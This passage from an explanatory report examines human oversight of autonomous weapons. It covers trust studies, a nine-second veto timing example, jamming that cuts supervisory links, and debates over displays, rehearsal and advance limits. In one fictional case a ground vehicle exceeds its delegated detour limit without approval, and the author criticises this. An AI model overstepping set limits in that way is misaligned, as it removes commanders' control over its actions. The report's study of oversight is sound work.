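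Crews shot well without necessarily trusting the robotic vehicles. Despite substantial training, soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. The table gives average ratings from the vehicles' operators and gunners.

| Rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and other awareness equipment, from 0 to 100 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The vehicle is intelligent, from 1 to 7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
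| The vehicle is safe, from 1 to 7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| The vehicle is trustworthy, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Rating of its autonomous capability, from 1 to 7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Every rating of the vehicle was below the neutral score of 4. Gunners rated the autonomous driving poorly even though they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect the gunners had picked up the operators' opinion. The averages are rough because the Army had trained only eight soldiers for these roles and their answers varied widely.

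Low trust may have been appropriate, and driving by hand was a reasonable choice, because the vehicles had technical faults, safety limits kept them slow in autonomous mode, and display problems reduced what the crews could see. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* quotes Brig. Gen. Richard Coffman, who directed the Army's combat-vehicle team, as saying of the robots, "We're not there 100% yet." Being free to refuse automation helped Army aviators understand it in the cockpit study, but that freedom alone did not produce trust here.

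Brewer and colleagues also suggest that the systems may have done too little to explain their failures, which a better display could fix. To find out, they would have needed to compare each trust rating with how reliably the vehicle had just performed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell well-founded doubt from disuse. The gunnery scores don't help because they partly reflect what the soldiers did by hand.

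Brewer and colleagues also analysed the crews' speech, which they could record without stopping the exercise. In a typical run, words about perceiving, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6% to 8% of what the crew said, compared with about 4% in the run with the lowest score. They had transcripts of only four runs, so this is very weak evidence.

Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, searched about 300 physiological and behavioural measures from soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator for correlations with trust in the automation. Heart rate, breathing rate and variation in pupil size were among those that correlated. But if none of the 300 were related to trust, about 15 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Crowell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and plan studies that deliberately raise and lower trust, which would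 be a much better test.

In 2023, the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust. As part of that effort, an Army laboratory is responsible for developing test standards for weapons that use AI, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

### Flights with uncrewed wingmen

In a 2025 air-combat exercise at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries in flight. Hodges writes in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their situation awareness. The article includes no measurements of either and does not describe the cockpit controls.

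The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) published Lockheed Martin's summary of a flight in which someone aboard one aircraft commanded two others from a tablet. Those two, stand-ins for future uncrewed wingmen, launched, patrolled, engaged virtual threats and returned to base under autonomous control. Lockheed Martin mentions reduced workload but gives no data.

| Trial | What was real | Published data on awareness or understanding | Published data on trust |
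|---|---|---|---|
| Army route displays | Control software | Route predictions and inferences by ten people | None |
| Fort Carson gunnery, 2020 | Vehicles and ammunition | None | Crew ratings |
| Eglin flight, 2025 | Fighters and uncrewed aircraft | None | None |
| Iowa flight, 2026 | Aircraft, with virtual threats | None | None |

The flights are demonstrations, and they are good evidence that software can carry out orders sent from another aircraft. They give no evidence that a pilot would notice if a wingman misidentified a target, because neither account mentions a mistake. Smith and Schnell's live manoeuvring flights came closer to an evaluation because they compared trust and workload with and without an aid.

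### Nine seconds to stop a launch

Even a well-tested display is useless if the engagement ends before anyone can read it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) discusses the common demand for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Control is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to take in the information and decide, and some engagements are too short for that.

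In an invented example, a missile flies towards a base at 600 metres a second, and radar detects it 12 km away, 20 seconds before impact. The base's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 3 km from the base. The missile reaches that distance (12,000 − 3,000) / 600 = 15 seconds after detection. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 12 seconds of detection. The software launches it at the 12-second mark unless the operator vetoes the launch.

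| Seconds after detection | Event | Missile's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar detects the missile | 12.0 km |
| 3 | Software classifies it and alerts the operator | 10.2 km |
| 5 | Operator notices the alert | 9.0 km |
| 8 | Operator has read the classification and the reason for it | 7.2 km |
| 12 | Interceptor launches | 4.8 km |
| 13 | Operator finishes checking for friendly aircraft and faulty sensors | 4.2 km |
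| 15 | Operator decides that the track is friendly | 3.0 km |
| 16 | Operator presses the veto button | 2.4 km |

The operator needs 13 seconds to check the track but has only nine before the system launches an interceptor. If the track is a friendly aircraft, the operator vetoes the launch four seconds too late, one second after the interceptor reaches the aircraft. Requiring the operator's approval before launch would prevent that mistake, but a real missile would get through while the operator was still checking.

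A better display could make up the missing four seconds. Suppose a distinctive sound cuts the time to notice the alert from two seconds to one, a shorter reason cuts reading from three seconds to one, and a single indicator for friendly aircraft and sensor faults cuts checking from five seconds to two. The operator then needs seven seconds and presses the button at second 10. A radar that detected the missile 2.4 km farther out would also provide the four seconds.

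The two seconds to spare disappear if the operator is looking at another screen or a second missile arrives. If the missile flies twice as fast, the interceptor must launch by second 4.5, which leaves 1.5 seconds after the alert. A person might manage to press a button in that time, but Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) explain that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not meaningful control.

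Jamming can also prevent an operator from vetoing an aircraft's actions, however long the engagement lasts, by cutting contact with the aircraft. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a system that depends on a continuous link gives the enemy something to attack.

### The case for better displays

Supporters of better displays can reply that much of what a supervisor needs to know is available before the last few seconds. A display could have shown the *Gettysburg* watch team that its identification equipment was failing long before a missile seemed to be approaching. Many decisions also allow minutes, as with Aircraft 3 and the helicopters.

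A person may also know something that the software does not, and a display brings the two sets of information together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to agree on where the enemy was. Ramos authorised fire, but it went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

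Ramos would still leave the decision to a person, at least in ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude. The time limit alone would suggest roughly the reverse, because a soldier can have only moments to decide in the cluttered settings that most need human judgement.

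No trial described here has shown that a better display leads crews to stop more wrong engagements, and this lack of live evidence is the weak point of the position. At Fort Carson, equipment meant to improve awareness was itself unreliable, which added to the crews' distrust.

### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher who helped develop play-calling interfaces, proposes moving much of the explanation out of the mission and into planning, training and debriefing. A supervisor who follows all of the software's reasoning during the mission repeats much of its work, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. An explanation given the day before can take an hour. During the mission, the supervisor then only has to recognise behaviour that supervisor and software have already gone through together. An operator who had rehearsed radar detours, for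 example, might need only the words "Avoiding radar" beside Aircraft 3.

Armies already treat human subordinates this way. Madison and colleagues describe the Army's confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and its back briefing, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. Planning software could also give a back briefing before take-off, listing which signals it would treat as air-defence radars and how far the aircraft would fly to avoid them. The operator could then point out that the coast has a port full of ships' radars while there was still time to change the settings.

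In *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, Cantwell (2026) reports from a panel of officers that US Air Force pilots working with uncrewed wingmen at first demanded as much information and control as possible. They asked for less as they gained confidence through repeated practice, especially in virtual environments. They may have learned which data they could safely ignore, or they may have become complacent. Finding out which would require testing whether practised pilots still catch mistakes with the sparser display.

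The same panel wanted software that can explain after a flight what it did and why, in "pilot language". Debriefing could also give supervisors the correct answers, which they usually lack. An operator who learned each evening which of the day's radar warnings had come from ships could base their trust in the receiver on its record.

Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested ways of reviewing a mission. Their 66 participants, recruited at two universities, each supervised two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves by fixed rules, slowing or stopping at certain hazards, and sometimes marked the wrong objects as targets. After the first mission, an experimenter reviewed four moments from it with each participant, who then did a second.

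Every participant heard a spoken account of what they should have done. One group also watched a recording of the screen, and another watched a replay in the spectator interface. This interface used colour to show when each vehicle was driving itself and which hazards mattered, and it displayed the participant's own steering and braking. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT questions during five pauses in each mission.

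| Review | Average gain in performance | Average gain in awareness | Gain in awareness among people who started below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator interface | 24% | 19% | 72% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| Spoken account only | 20% | 20% | 42% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The large gain among people with low initial awareness is worth testing again, but it comes from only 28 people split across three groups (p = 0.10). All three groups performed better in the second mission, but practice could explain that improvement, since no group went without a review.

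The experiment does not support the idea that people learn more from a more elaborate replay. It provides little evidence for or against Miller's proposal, because it did not compare explanations given after a mission with explanations given during one.

A harder problem for this position is that lessons go out of date when the software changes. An officer on the Air Force panel hoped that crews could fly, criticise the software and have an improved version the next day. A pilot who has learned when to doubt one version may doubt the next in the wrong places. Instructors can also teach the wrong lesson, as they did when they taught Patriot crews to trust the system.

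### Deciding before the engagement starts

The third position is that control has to come mainly from decisions made in advance. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. They model this on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who borrowed the idea of advance directives from medicine, where patients decide beforehand what care they would accept.

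In the missile example, the commander could permit an automatic launch only against objects that fly faster than 500 metres a second and approach from the sea, and only when no friendly aircraft are due. A friendly jet returning at 250 metres a second could not trigger a launch, even if the software classified it as a missile. The software can check these conditions almost instantly, and they still apply when the operator is busy or the enemy is jamming the link. Unlike an operator with nine seconds to decide, the commander can spend hours on the decision, take legal advice and answer for the result.

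Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, with estimates of travel time, the risk of detection and energy use. The commander chooses the middle option and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

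They present this as disciplined initiative, and with a life at stake it probably was the right choice. But the vehicle exceeded its delegated limit without approval because it judged that the commander's broader purpose justified doing so. This exposes a weakness in the proposal, since a weapon that reasoned the same way could decide that the purpose of an attack justified striking something outside its permitted area. A commander therefore needs to specify which limits the machine may exceed when it loses contact and which it may never exceed.

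Limits also work only for situations that someone has foreseen. The broad criteria that led Patriot to classify a friendly jet as a missile were set in advance, too. If an ally's aircraft arrives unannounced, the condition that no friendly aircraft are due will appear to be met when it is not.

This position still requires a display. The commander in the story used one to compare the routes. In the missile example, someone has to see that automatic launch is on, which limits are in force and whether the information behind those limits is still current.

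### What evidence would separate the three positions

All three can accept that supervisors need some display, some preparation and some limits, but they disagree about which prevents the most harm when time is short. An experiment could compare these measures by having trained crews defend a base with either a basic or an improved display, after either brief instruction or full rehearsals with debriefings, and with either broad or narrow limits on automatic fire. The time available to intervene would range from 5 seconds to 4 minutes.

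The software would need to make mistakes, only some of which the planners had foreseen. The researchers would count how many wrong engagements and how many right ones each arrangement prevented.

| Result | Position that it would favour |
|---|---|
| The improved display stops more wrong engagements even among well-prepared crews with narrow limits, including mistakes that nobody foresaw | Better displays |
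| Well-prepared crews do as well with a few words on the screen as with a full explanation | Explanation before and after missions |
| Narrow limits prevent most wrong engagements at little cost in right ones, and neither the display nor preparation adds much | Command decisions made in advance |

Whether the findings hold may well depend on how much time the operator has. An improved display might help an operator who has 60 seconds, help only slightly at 15 seconds and make no difference at 5. Commanders could use the point where the benefit disappears to decide which engagements an operator can realistically supervise.

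The unforeseen mistakes would be the most informative, because rehearsals and limits can cover only what people have thought of. Miller's proposal would also need a test that Dallas and colleagues did not run. It would include a group that gets no review and a second mission some weeks later, after the software has changed.

Researchers could do parts of this in the field. In a repeat of the Fort Carson exercise without live ammunition, they could make a robotic vehicle choose a bad route at planned times and ask the crew to rate their trust before and after each bad choice. Flights like the one in Iowa already use virtual threats. Adding virtual friendly aircraft would let researchers measure how often a pilot stops a wingman from attacking one, and how many seconds that takes.
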